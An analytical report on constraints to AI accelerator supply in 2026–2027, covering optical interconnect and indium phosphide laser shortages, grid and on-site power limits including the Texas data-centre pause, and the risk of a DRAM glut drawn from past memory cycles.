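Large models run on many chips at once. Patel gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that served its model from 160 GPUs at a time. Even with Nvidia's current racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, that many would need three racks. By his figures, data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about ten times slower between chips in the same rack, and about ten times slower again between racks.

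Suppose a chip computes for one millisecond and then has to exchange 100 megabytes of data before it can continue:

| Where the data moves | Terabytes a second | Transfer time | Share of time spent computing | Gain from a chip that computes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the chip | 10 | 0.01 ms | 99% | 98% |
| Within the rack | 1 | 0.1 ms | 91% | 83% |
| Between racks | 0.1 | 1 ms | 50% | 33% |

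In the bottom row, doubling the chip's speed adds 33% to output, while moving the same data at rack speed would add 82%. Real systems do better than this because they can compute and send data at the same time, and engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack.

Patel cites the roughly 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell mentioned earlier as evidence that this matters in practice. He compares how they run DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second. Blackwell's raw calculating speed is only two or three times Hopper's.

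The manufacturing process can't explain the gap, since it is much the same for both generations. Both models also use 8-bit numbers, so Blackwell gains little from being able to calculate with 4-bit ones. That leaves a factor of about 7 to 10 for faster links, faster memory, better software and other changes between the generations. Patel says these improvements compound and doesn't separate their effects. Measuring the effect of the links alone would require running the same chips on two different networks.

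The gap also depends on the response speed required. A slower system can often reach 100 tokens a second for each user only by serving fewer users at once, which wastes much of its capacity. The gap would probably be smaller for work that doesn't need a quick response.

Even if faster links explained most of the gap, link speed wouldn't limit how many accelerators can be made. A company with slow links needs more chips to do the same work, which worsens the shortages of wafers and memory.

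The obvious remedy is to connect more chips at rack speed. Larger groups need optical links because copper cables become impractical beyond one or two metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal*. Lumentum expects to ship lasers for these links in volume from the second half of 2027, for systems that its main customer will deploy in 2028. Until then, most demand for lasers comes from links between racks.

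### Which lasers are short

An optical transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back. It contains lasers, a signal processor and other optical parts. Some transceivers use electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs), in which one chip holds both the laser and the part that encodes data in its light. Others use a simpler continuous-wave (CW) laser, which shines steadily while a separate silicon chip encodes the data. Manufacturers make both kinds of laser from indium phosphide, a compound that emits light much better than silicon does.

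TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) reported that Nvidia had reserved so much EML capacity that lead times stretched beyond 2027. Nvidia had expected to rely less on ordinary transceivers by then, but its plans to build optics into its own hardware were running late. By June 2026 Google and Meta were reserving laser capacity too, according to TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity of EML* (2026).

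Lumentum gives the most detail on what is in short supply. The table draws on StatementDog's transcript of the company's August call, *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and on the summary of an earlier call in StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

| Laser | Main use | Lumentum's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EML | Transceivers in current clusters | Shortfall still around 30%; long-term agreements cover all capacity to the end of 2027 |
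| CW | Transceivers with silicon photonics | Demand well above supply |
| High-power | Optics placed beside or inside the chip package | "Way behind" demand |
| Pump | Long links between data centres | Sold out for the foreseeable future |

The last two rows matter least for installing accelerators in 2026, although they look the worst. Pump lasers boost signals between data centres, and a data centre can run its accelerators without a faster connection to another site. High-power lasers mostly go into new designs. Lumentum expected to sell about $50 million of them in the last quarter of the year, a small part of its revenue.

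The EML shortage does affect current clusters. But Lumentum also expected to make over 50% more EMLs in the December quarter than a year earlier, and its total revenue in the September quarter rose 136%, as RTTNews' *Lumentum Q1 Earnings Surges, Shares Fall On Acquisition News* (2026) reported. The shortfall stayed about the same in percentage terms because demand was growing quickly as well. (It is also unclear whether 30% means that Lumentum could fill 70% of demand, or that demand was 30% above supply, in which case it could fill 77%.)

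### How fast laser supply can grow

TrendForce expected laser makers to double their combined capacity for EMLs and CW lasers to 50.7 million a month in 2026. If capacity rose steadily over the year from half that level, they could make about 456 million lasers. An 800-gigabit-a-second transceiver that uses 100-gigabit EMLs needs eight of them, so that output would be enough for about 57 million transceivers. In December 2025 TrendForce had forecast shipments of nearly 63 million, counting only models of 800 gigabits and above.

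This suggests a shortage of about 10%, but the estimate is rough. Some lasers fail testing or go to other customers. On the other hand, several data channels can share one CW laser, so some transceivers need fewer than eight.

The forecast of 63 million may also be too high. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecast that the market's value would grow by 57%, from $16.5 billion to $26 billion. If the number of transceivers rose 2.6-fold, as forecast in December, the average price would have to fall by about 40%, which is unlikely during a shortage. At constant prices, $26 billion would buy about 38 million transceivers. The two forecasts may cover different products, or shortages may have held back shipments. In April TrendForce called component shortages the main obstacle to expansion and said that the need to align optical parts precisely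 also limited output.

Customers are paying for some of the new capacity. In March 2026 Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of two rivals, Lumentum and Coherent, and committed to buying their products. According to Zacks' *COHR Q1 Earnings Call Highlights AI Demand and Higher Growth Targets*, Coherent has since signed a five-year agreement worth about $20 billion with another large AI customer, and revenue from it is due to start growing in early 2028. These commitments are good evidence that buyers expect optical parts to stay scarce, but much of the money is for products due later.

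Existing indium phosphide factories can expand quickly, but new ones take longer, even when a company starts with a working chip plant. Coherent doubled its indium phosphide capacity in the year to autumn 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Lumentum bought a chip plant in North Carolina in March 2026 and is converting it to indium phosphide. It doesn't expect revenue from the plant until early 2028, or full production until the end of that year at the earliest, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* (2026).

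The blank indium phosphide wafers, called substrates, could become the next problem. Lumentum has agreed to pay the American supplier AXT two successive deposits of $43.5 million each to reserve substrates through 2031. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in August that the company was "probably pretty comfortable" but might need more within a quarter or two. Coherent says it has secured enough from several suppliers.

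### Switch chips compete for the same wafers

Some network shortages result from wafer shortages. Chiam and colleagues reported that Nvidia's NVLink 6 and Spectrum 6 switches and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 need N3 wafers. The signal processors in the newest transceivers need them too.

A company that designs both GPUs and network chips can fix a shortage of switches by making slightly fewer GPUs. Suppose every 20 wafers of GPUs need one wafer of network chips, and Nvidia has 2,100 wafers. If it uses 2,010 for GPUs and 90 for network chips, it can connect only 1,800 wafers' worth of GPUs. Moving ten wafers from GPUs to network chips raises that to 2,000, so Nvidia makes 0.5% fewer GPUs but can put 11% more into service.

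The example is simplified, because chips take months to make and Broadcom has to get its own wafers from TSMC. But it shows why a lasting shortage of switch chips would be surprising while TSMC is still making plenty of accelerators.

### What buyers can do without

An AI company that pays more for lasers probably takes most of them from other AI companies, as it does with HBM. If AI companies can get around this constraint, it is mainly by designing clusters that use fewer optical parts.

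The next table shows how many transceivers each accelerator needs in a network with two layers of switches. Each accelerator has one link to the lower layer, and each optical link has a transceiver at both ends. In the full-speed design, there are as many links between the layers as accelerators.

| Design | Transceivers per accelerator | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Optical links throughout, at full speed | 4 | None |
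| Half as many links between switch layers | 3 | Slower when distant chips exchange a lot of data |
| Copper from accelerator to first switch | 2 | The switch must be within a metre or two |
| Copper, and half as many links between layers | 1 | Both |

A cluster small enough for one layer of switches needs two transceivers per accelerator, or none if copper cables can reach every chip. A very large cluster with three layers of switches needs six per accelerator in the full-speed design.

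DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, which would need 104 million transceivers at four each. That is 65% more than TrendForce's original forecast for 2026, but nearly three times the 38 million implied by TrendForce's figure for the market's value. If copper cables linked the accelerators to the first switch, they would need 52 million transceivers, which laser makers could probably support even starting from 38 million in 2026. Many clusters already use some of these savings, so buyers can't count on getting them all again. Google and Amazon also design their networks differently from Nvidia.

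Other substitutes relieve only part of the shortage:

- CW lasers can replace scarce EMLs, but both need indium phosphide. In December 2025 TrendForce also warned that long waits for equipment and labour-intensive testing were slowing CW production.
- Transceivers without a signal processor, known as linear pluggable optics, save power and N3 wafers but still need lasers.
- Slower transceivers can use older parts. Moving from 1,600 to 800 gigabits a second replaces eight 200-gigabit lasers with eight 100-gigabit ones, so it halves the speed without reducing the number of lasers.

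Several smaller clusters can replace a large one for answering users' requests, as long as each is large enough to run the model. They are a poor substitute for training one large model, because all the chips have to exchange data, so a weaker network hurts training much more. A cloud company with too few optical parts could use its best network for training and serve users from its other racks.

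Mint, citing Reuters, reported a proposed American ban on new Chinese optical transceivers. The ban could worsen the shortage because it would push buyers towards suppliers that are already short of lasers. Chinese companies are planning indium phosphide factories. Hurlston said in August that they had not yet affected Lumentum's business, but he has an interest in playing down new competitors.

The constraint will probably tighten in 2028, when companies start to replace the copper links between neighbouring chips with optical ones. These links carry much more data than the links between racks, so making them all optical would require roughly ten times the optical capacity per accelerator. Lumentum is already furthest behind on the lasers for some of these designs. If the lasers run short, companies can keep building racks with copper links, and the accelerators will still work, though in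 smaller groups connected by fast links.

Interconnect therefore looks like a soft constraint on the number of accelerators, at least through 2027. It limits performance more firmly, because every way of using fewer optical parts, except using copper over short distances, tends to leave chips waiting longer for data.

The judgement would change if cloud companies reported that large numbers of delivered accelerators had waited three months or more for transceivers or switches, in finished buildings with power available. A delay of a few weeks would be weaker evidence, since it postpones installations without reducing how many a company can complete each year after that. If companies left accelerators idle when they could have connected them with a slower network, that would also be evidence, because it would mean the substitutes above are worth much less to buyers than they seem to be.

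## The view that electricity and data centres are the limit

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes him as saying that his problem was a lack of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power, rather than the supply of chips.

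Others have since made the same case for the whole industry. DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, from June 2026, argues that electricity exists but may not reach data centres on time. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, but it assumes this and does not set out to prove it.

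Nadella's remark is the best of this evidence, because a company gains little by admitting that it bought chips it can't use. But he gave no numbers, and some waiting is normal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and OpenAI's first use of it. Accelerator companies were also using nearly all the world's HBM at the time, so a shortage of buildings at Microsoft is consistent with an industry-wide shortage of memory.

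### Why grid connections take years

Before a grid operator connects a large power plant or data centre, it simulates the flow of electricity at peak demand. If the new site would overload any lines or transformers (which change the voltage of electricity), the utility has to upgrade them first. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Data centres have a separate queue, so 55 months isn't their typical wait, but they need electricity from some of the plants waiting to be connected.

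Speculative projects make the queues longer. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. When a developer withdraws a project, the operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it, because those studies relied on the developer paying for certain upgrades.

Generating power on site avoids the queue, but the most efficient gas plants need large turbines, which are also scarce. Patel said Google was already paying deposits in 2026 for turbines due in 2028 and 2029. His interviewer said Elon Musk had found waits beyond 2030 for the blades of one turbine. A site with its own generators still needs transformers to supply its servers, though it may not need the largest ones, which connect to high-voltage lines.

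### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to ERCOT, the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. ERCOT put the next approvals on hold the same day in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026).

The order had large gaps. It didn't ban construction, automatically affect existing sites or cover the parts of Texas outside ERCOT, according to *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026). In September Abbott closed one gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air permits that on-site gas generators need. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center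 Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

The grid audit took longer. ERCOT planned to present its findings on 10 December, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January. She has promised to halt data-centre projects until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

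When Abbott ordered the audit, customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). This was more than five times the grid's record demand. The head of the state's utility regulator had already said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". The length of the queue is poor evidence of a shortage, because developers often ask for power at several sites and build at one. Chip buyers may similarly order the same memory from several suppliers.

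The pause probably had little effect on how many accelerators went into service in 2026. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus by 10 September, and Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two came online around the start of November. Most of the projects that Abbott held up would have opened later. If Hinojosa keeps her promise, Texas could lose a significant amount of new capacity in 2027 and 2028.

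### Power from outside the grid

Patel thinks American data centres can get the power they need, at a higher price. His firm tracks more than 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, which together have orders from data centres for hundreds of gigawatts.

Some companies adapt aircraft engines to generate electricity. About ten make reciprocating engines, which work like a large diesel engine, and carmakers' suppliers have spare capacity because they are selling fewer engines for vehicles. The cloud company Nebius runs ship engines at a New Jersey data centre it built for Microsoft. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells and can expand production quickly. Patel expects each of these sources, as well as solar panels with batteries, to provide tens of gigawatts.

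Musk's company xAI has already shown that generating power on site can work. According to Works in Progress, its Memphis data centre could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there.

The existing grid could also supply more power. Utilities build it for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that adding enough batteries and backup plants to cover those hours would free about 20% of the American grid, or roughly 200 gigawatts, for data centres, though he admits that the regulation would be difficult. Data centres could get much of the same benefit by agreeing to use less power at peak times or switch to their own generators.

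DIGITIMES also reports that developers are moving to on-site turbines and fuel cells. This supports Patel's argument at least as much as DIGITIMES's own headline, because it means power is a constraint that developers can work around to some extent.

### What expensive power adds to the cost of computing

Patel puts the cost of running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, including the chip, the building and the electricity. If power costs twice as much, he says, the total rises to $1.50:

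0.10 / 1.40 = 7%

Ten cents an hour for electricity is somewhat low. Epoch AI uses an illustrative figure of 1.5 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server. If cooling and losses add 25%, ten cents covers an hour's electricity at about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the hourly total would start at about $1.45, and doubling the price of power would raise it by 10%.

Generating equipment is also cheap compared with the chips. Patel says a combined-cycle plant (a gas plant that also generates electricity from its waste heat) costs about $1,500 per kilowatt and that alternatives can cost up to $3,500. A gigawatt of computing needs about 1.25 gigawatts of supply, so choosing the most expensive alternative over a combined-cycle plant would add $2.5 billion, or 5%, to the $50 billion he estimates for the whole gigawatt, and spare generators would add a little more.

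A company would do better to pay double for power than to leave its chips in a warehouse for six months while it waits for the grid. If an accelerator has a useful life of five years, that delay wastes 10% of it.

Besides paying for power, a company has to find workers and get permits. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site at its peak, according to Patel's interviewer. At that rate, 20 gigawatts under construction at once would need about 83,000 workers, and 100 gigawatts would need more than 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks builders will cope by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with their power and cooling equipment, so there is less wiring and plumbing to do on site.

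Patel's optimism about permits looks less justified now than when he gave the interview. He recommended Texas as a place where builders could avoid much of the permitting process, but a few months later the governor halted grid approvals and air permits there.

### Chips and powered sites compared

The best test of the two views would be to compare the accelerators sold each year with the new powered capacity available for them. The public figures allow only a rough comparison.

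Epoch AI estimates that all the AI accelerators sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts worldwide, including cooling. It multiplies each model's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data centre. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the total computing power of these chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year, so the power the chips need should grow about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, chips sold in 2025 account for about 17 of the 30 gigawatts, or 14 without cooling and losses.

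For powered capacity, Patel gives a figure of 20 gigawatts for the United States in 2026. He says the country has over 70% of AI data centres, so the world total would be up to 29 gigawatts if new sites follow the same pattern. For later years he gives only data centres' share of American power, which he expects to rise from 3 or 4% to 10% by 2028. On a grid of one terawatt, that means about 65 gigawatts more in two to three years.

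The table leaves out cooling and losses.

| Year | New chips, worldwide | New powered capacity, United States | New powered capacity, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 GW | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2026 | 33 GW if the trend continued | 20 GW | Up to 29 GW |
| 2027 | 31 GW from N3 wafers, plus chips on other processes | 17 to 26 GW | 25 to 37 GW |

Powered capacity looks slightly smaller than what new chips would need in 2026, but the gap is too small to be conclusive, and the two ranges overlap in 2027. If computing power grew 2.8-fold in 2026 instead of 3.3-fold, new chips would need only 24 gigawatts, less than the powered capacity. The 3.3-fold rate could well be too high, since the same trend would require 77 gigawatts of new chips in 2027, far more than TSMC's planned N3 wafers could provide.

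The normal delay between sale and installation also accounts for the gap. With sales growing this fast, a three-month delay means that about 27 gigawatts are ready for installation in 2026, compared with the 33 gigawatts sold that year. Those 27 gigawatts are less than the 29 gigawatts of powered capacity.

A more basic problem with Patel's 20 gigawatts is that he appears to count only equipment in service, which needs both chips and power. His total would leave out an empty building with a working power supply, so the true amount of new powered capacity may be higher. A weakness of his forecast for 2028 is that it includes data centres that don't run AI. The forecast would also imply less new capacity if he meant a share of the electricity used rather than of what the grid can supply, because average use is much lower.

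Gartner (2026) forecast that data centres worldwide would use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 447 in 2025. The increase equals a constant draw of only 13 gigawatts. This may still be consistent with the table, because data centres rarely draw their full rated power, and one that opens in December adds almost nothing to the year's consumption.

### How both shortages can exist at once

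Accelerators are easy to ship, but a grid connection serves only one place. A power shortage in Texas therefore reduces the world's computing capacity only if no other site can use the chips in time.

Suppose chipmakers can supply 30 gigawatts of accelerators in a year, and powered sites exist for 34 gigawatts: 8 in Texas, 14 in the rest of the United States and 12 elsewhere. If Texas loses 2 gigawatts to a pause, the world still has sites for 32, so chips remain the limit even though developers in Texas are short of power. If Texas loses 5 gigawatts, sites remain for only 29, and power becomes the limit.

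A company can also be short of power one month and chips the next, because chips arrive steadily while a building usually gets its power all at once. Chips that arrive in March for a building that opens in June will sit in storage until then, even if the company has spare capacity by July.

In practice, companies can't move accelerators quite so freely. Roland Berger's *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026) explains that getting power to the building isn't enough, because modern racks also need far more power and cooling in a small space. An older data centre with spare electricity may be unable to run them.

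Politics also restricts the choice of country. China connected 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal, but American export controls limit which chips can go there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, and that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Because so much of the industry is in one country, a local shortage could become global if a few more states acted like Texas.

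### What a global power shortage would look like

If power limited the whole industry, finished accelerators would pile up. Nvidia's total inventory is a poor measure of this because it includes memory and other parts. Better evidence would be several large cloud companies reporting, as Nadella did, that they had chips they couldn't plug in, and that those chips had sat unused for much longer than the usual few months.

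If electricity and data centres were the limit, the price of new accelerators would fall while the rent for powered buildings rose. The rent for accelerators already in service would be weaker evidence, because it covers the power connection as well as the chip. Patel says some AI labs have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s, a dollar above cost, but a shortage of either chips or power could explain that.

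Labs signed contracts to keep using old H100s for another two or three years, which suggests that new chips were scarcer than power in early 2026. If companies had plenty of new chips but too little power, they would unplug the H100s and use the electricity for Blackwells, which do much more work per watt. However, some of the buildings may not be able to cool newer racks, which would be another reason to keep the H100s.

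In a global power shortage, buyers would also defer orders for chips. In late October, the four largest cloud companies kept their spending plans for 2026, according to *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026). This is only mild evidence against such a shortage, because these budgets also pay for buildings, and a company could move money from chips to power without changing the total.

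Smaller companies might instead defer orders because they can't borrow. In Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, Musk says lenders have almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for most of their revenue. If one of those companies has a finished building with power and still delays an order, it has probably run out of money.

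## The view that memory will be in surplus before 2030

All the shortage forecasts discussed so far depend on demand for accelerators continuing to exceed what the industry can make. Memory makers have added capacity in expectation of that kind of demand several times before, and lost a lot of money when it didn't arrive.

*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, DIGITIMES, July 2026) reported that investors were reconsidering whether record spending on AI data centres could push DRAM back into oversupply. SK Hynix's new site at Yongin could start adding to supply in 2028. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, CSIS, September 2026) listed future overcapacity among the questions that the AI memory boom raises for the United States.

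Investors had already acted on such doubts. Gray reports in *Korea’s Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion* that SK Hynix's shares fell 38% and Samsung's 29% between 22 June and 16 July. But Gray also mentions rising energy costs and the Korean market's heavy dependence on two companies, so fear of a glut doesn't fully explain the crash.

The effect of a memory surplus on AI chips depends on its cause. If memory makers produce more than the available wafers, packaging and power can use, memory will get cheap but accelerators will stay scarce. The shortage of AI hardware would end only if buyers wanted fewer accelerators, which would leave every component in surplus.

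### How a memory shortage turns into a glut

Memory makers tend to expand when prices are high, because they have the money and their customers are pressing them for more supply. Each company knows that its rivals are probably building too, but it will lose market share if it holds back. The new factories therefore tend to open at around the same time, in a market that nobody could predict clearly when construction started two years earlier.

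Once a factory is open, stopping production rarely pays. Suppose a chip costs $4 to make, of which $3 covers the building and machines the company has already paid for and $1 covers materials and power. If the price is $2, the company loses $2 on every chip it makes, but it would lose $3 for each chip it didn't make. So it keeps producing, and so do its competitors. Ordinary DRAM from different makers is nearly interchangeable, so no company can hold its price for long while the others cut theirs.

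Customers make the swing larger by stockpiling during shortages. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers. A buyer that uses 100 chips a week might normally keep eight weeks' worth in stock. If it decides to keep twelve during a shortage, it needs 400 extra chips, which it can build up over half a year by buying 115 a week. When it later runs the stock back down at the same speed, it buys only 85 a week, so its orders fall by more than a quarter even though it still uses 100.

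Stocks can grow much larger than that. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts memory inventory in the first quarter of 2023 at 31 weeks. Conditions were normal again by 2024.

### Six earlier downturns

The table lists the main DRAM downturns since the mid-1990s. The price falls are approximate and run from the peak to the lowest point for a common chip of the time. Part of each fall, especially in the 1990s, came from the normal decline in the cost of making a chip.

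| Downturn | Length | Price fall | Effect on the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1995 to 1998 | About 3 years | Over 90% | Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron |
| Mid-2000 to late 2001 | About 18 months | About 90% | Creditors rescued Hynix; Toshiba left ordinary DRAM |
| End of 2006 to early 2009 | About 2 years | About 90% | Qimonda, a German maker, became insolvent |
| Mid-2010 to 2012 | About 2 years | About 80% | Elpida, Japan's last large maker, went bankrupt |
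| Late 2018 to end of 2019 | About 15 months | About 65% | SK Hynix's operating profit fell 87% in 2019 |
| Late 2021 to late 2023 | About 2 years | About two-thirds | SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023; Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year |

Micron bought Elpida in 2013, which left three large DRAM makers. Having few suppliers seems to protect the companies better than it protects prices. None of the three has gone bankrupt since, but prices still fell by about two-thirds in both of the last two downturns.

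### Why this cycle might be different

#### Three disciplined suppliers

IDC (2026) says the major producers are deliberately limiting supply, choosing profit over volume, but warns that the conditions behind the boom "won't hold indefinitely". The producers can afford to expand. In its *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, TechInsights forecasts that they will have about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, some 65% more than in the whole previous decade. That money could also keep them going through a long slump.

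Memory makers' restraint in adding capacity appears to be weakening. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts a 50% increase in DRAM capacity over 2026 to 2028 and says the timetable has been brought forward by more than six months. China's CXMT, which has strong state backing, is also expanding. By Gray's figures, Samsung and SK Hynix had 63% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026 and Micron had 24%, leaving about 13% for CXMT and all others. A share of that size is enough to affect the market if a company is willing to sell at a loss.

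#### Long contracts and prepayments

Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, argue that memory makers have finally found a way to suppress the price cycle by signing larger and longer agreements with fewer customers. Smaller buyers are signing longer agreements too. Evertiq's *It's gotten worse* (2026) describes companies moving from the spot market, where they buy at the day's price, to agreements of six months to two years. People News' *DRAM漲價恐提前反轉 為何阿里巴巴、騰訊成變數？* reports that one customer of Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese maker, wants to replace its three-month contract with a three-year one.

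Apple tried something similar in 2005, when it agreed to prepay $1.25 billion to five makers of flash memory, including Samsung and Hynix, for supplies through 2010. Prepayments from one buyer couldn't stop the industry from building too much, and flash prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

The solar industry is a harsher precedent. During a shortage of purified silicon in the 2000s, panel makers signed take-or-pay contracts lasting up to a decade, often with large deposits. The price later fell by more than 90%, and many panel makers renegotiated or defaulted. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of SolarWorld to pay its supplier Hemlock almost $800 million under such contracts. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

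Google and Microsoft are much richer than any solar company, so their promises are more reliable. But the money behind the contracts is small compared with Micron's sales. 莊, in *分析師反駁記憶體會供過於求！DRAM、HBM至少缺貨到2027年*, reports that Micron expected revenue of $50 billion in a single quarter, so the $32 billion of commitments behind its long-term agreements equals less than two months of sales. If the agreements covered half of Micron's sales at that rate for five years, they would be worth $500 billion, and the commitments would be about 6% of that.

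If a contract fixes the price and the market falls by two-thirds, the customer has a strong reason to demand a new contract. Micron could sue, but might not want to sue one of the few companies that buy at this scale. If the contract price follows the market, the customer has less reason to renegotiate, but the contract protects only Micron's sales volume. Analysts quoted by 莊 think the agreements may soften a downturn without ending the cycle, which seems right.

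Long-term contracts for memory have held so far, but under little pressure. In late 2026 some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases of server DRAM for 2027, but only the part outside their long-term agreements, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*. American cloud companies immediately bought what they gave up, so the memory makers had little reason to make concessions on the contracts. A drop in demand from several large buyers at once would be a harder test.

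#### Customers who pay for the factory

Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that some customers had reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines for them. Such offers show how badly these customers want memory, and they would shift some of the risk away from SK Hynix. But they wouldn't reduce the risk of a glut, because the new lines would add to supply whoever paid for them. SK Hynix might even have less reason to limit its expansion, since it would lose less of its own money if prices fell.

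Intel made a comparable bet in 1998, when it invested $500 million in Micron to speed up production of Rambus DRAM, a new type of memory. Most PC makers eventually chose cheaper memory, and the DRAM market still crashed in 2001.

#### HBM made to order

TechInsights also argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM isn't a commodity. A maker usually knows which accelerator a stack is for and has to pass the customer's tests, so it is less likely to build up a large inventory of HBM that nobody has ordered.

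Wafers are more flexible than HBM stacks. If HBM orders fell, a maker could use those wafers for ordinary DRAM instead, and at a trade ratio of 4 to 1, each would yield four times as many bits. Suppose 30% of DRAM wafers go to HBM, roughly the forecast for 2027. If a third of them moved back, the share making ordinary DRAM would rise from 70% to 80%, increasing its supply by 14% without new factories.

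Growing demand for HBM therefore delays a memory surplus, but a fall in that demand would make the surplus worse. This is the main reason the present cycle could be worse than earlier ones.

### What could weaken demand

Consumer demand has already fallen. Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 20% lower than a year earlier and PC shipments 22.5% lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *SSDs, laptops, and phones may get cheaper*. DRAM prices kept rising because cloud companies bought more, so whether a surplus develops now depends mostly on their budgets.

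Those budgets are still growing. In July, Bank of America estimated that hyperscalers would spend about $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027, TechCentral reported. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce expects spending to grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in the first year and 68% in the second.

By TrendForce's percentages, if the cloud companies spent 100 in 2025, they would spend 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would rise from 93 to 202 between 2026 and 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. That is hard to reconcile with a boom in accelerators, buildings and power, so the 68% share for memory in 2027 may be too high. If it is right, expensive memory is leaving less money for everything else, and buyers have a good reason to design servers that need less memory.

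A surplus could also increase the supply of AI chips by making memory cheaper. Cloud companies could spend the savings on more accelerators, as long as TSMC had the wafers and packaging to make them.

#### Spare capacity at Meta

TechCentral also mentions reports that Meta was looking for ways to sell excess AI computing capacity. The reports worried investors, since a company with too many accelerators may soon stop ordering more. But Meta could sell its excess only if another company was short of capacity, and that buyer would then need fewer new accelerators. The effect on orders would depend on how much capacity Meta had to spare, and TechCentral gives no figure.

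#### Money for the smaller cloud companies

Hyperscalers had raised about $244 billion by July 2026, and Bank of America saw no sign that this was causing financial stress. The neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI computing, are more exposed. Nvidia finances some of them, so some of today's demand for accelerators depends on its willingness to keep doing so. TrendForce warned in November that if Nvidia lent less, neoclouds would buy fewer servers and less of the memory that goes with them (聯合新聞網, *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*).

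#### Chinese buyers without GPUs

People News reports that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others ordered about six million Nvidia chips worth around $70 billion, and expected to receive about 1% of them over the next four months. The GPU shortage led Chinese cloud companies to cut their plans for flash storage, because storage drives are little use in AI servers without processors. The resulting surplus of flash does not make accelerators easier to get.

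#### Slower development of new models

By September 2026, calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI models were prominent enough that CSIS scheduled a discussion of what would come next. If a company paused training for a few weeks, its chip orders shouldn't change much, because it could use the same accelerators to serve its users, and the chips it has on order may be a year from delivery. A lasting limit on the size of training runs would matter more, since it would remove a reason to build the largest clusters.

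### Slower growth can be enough

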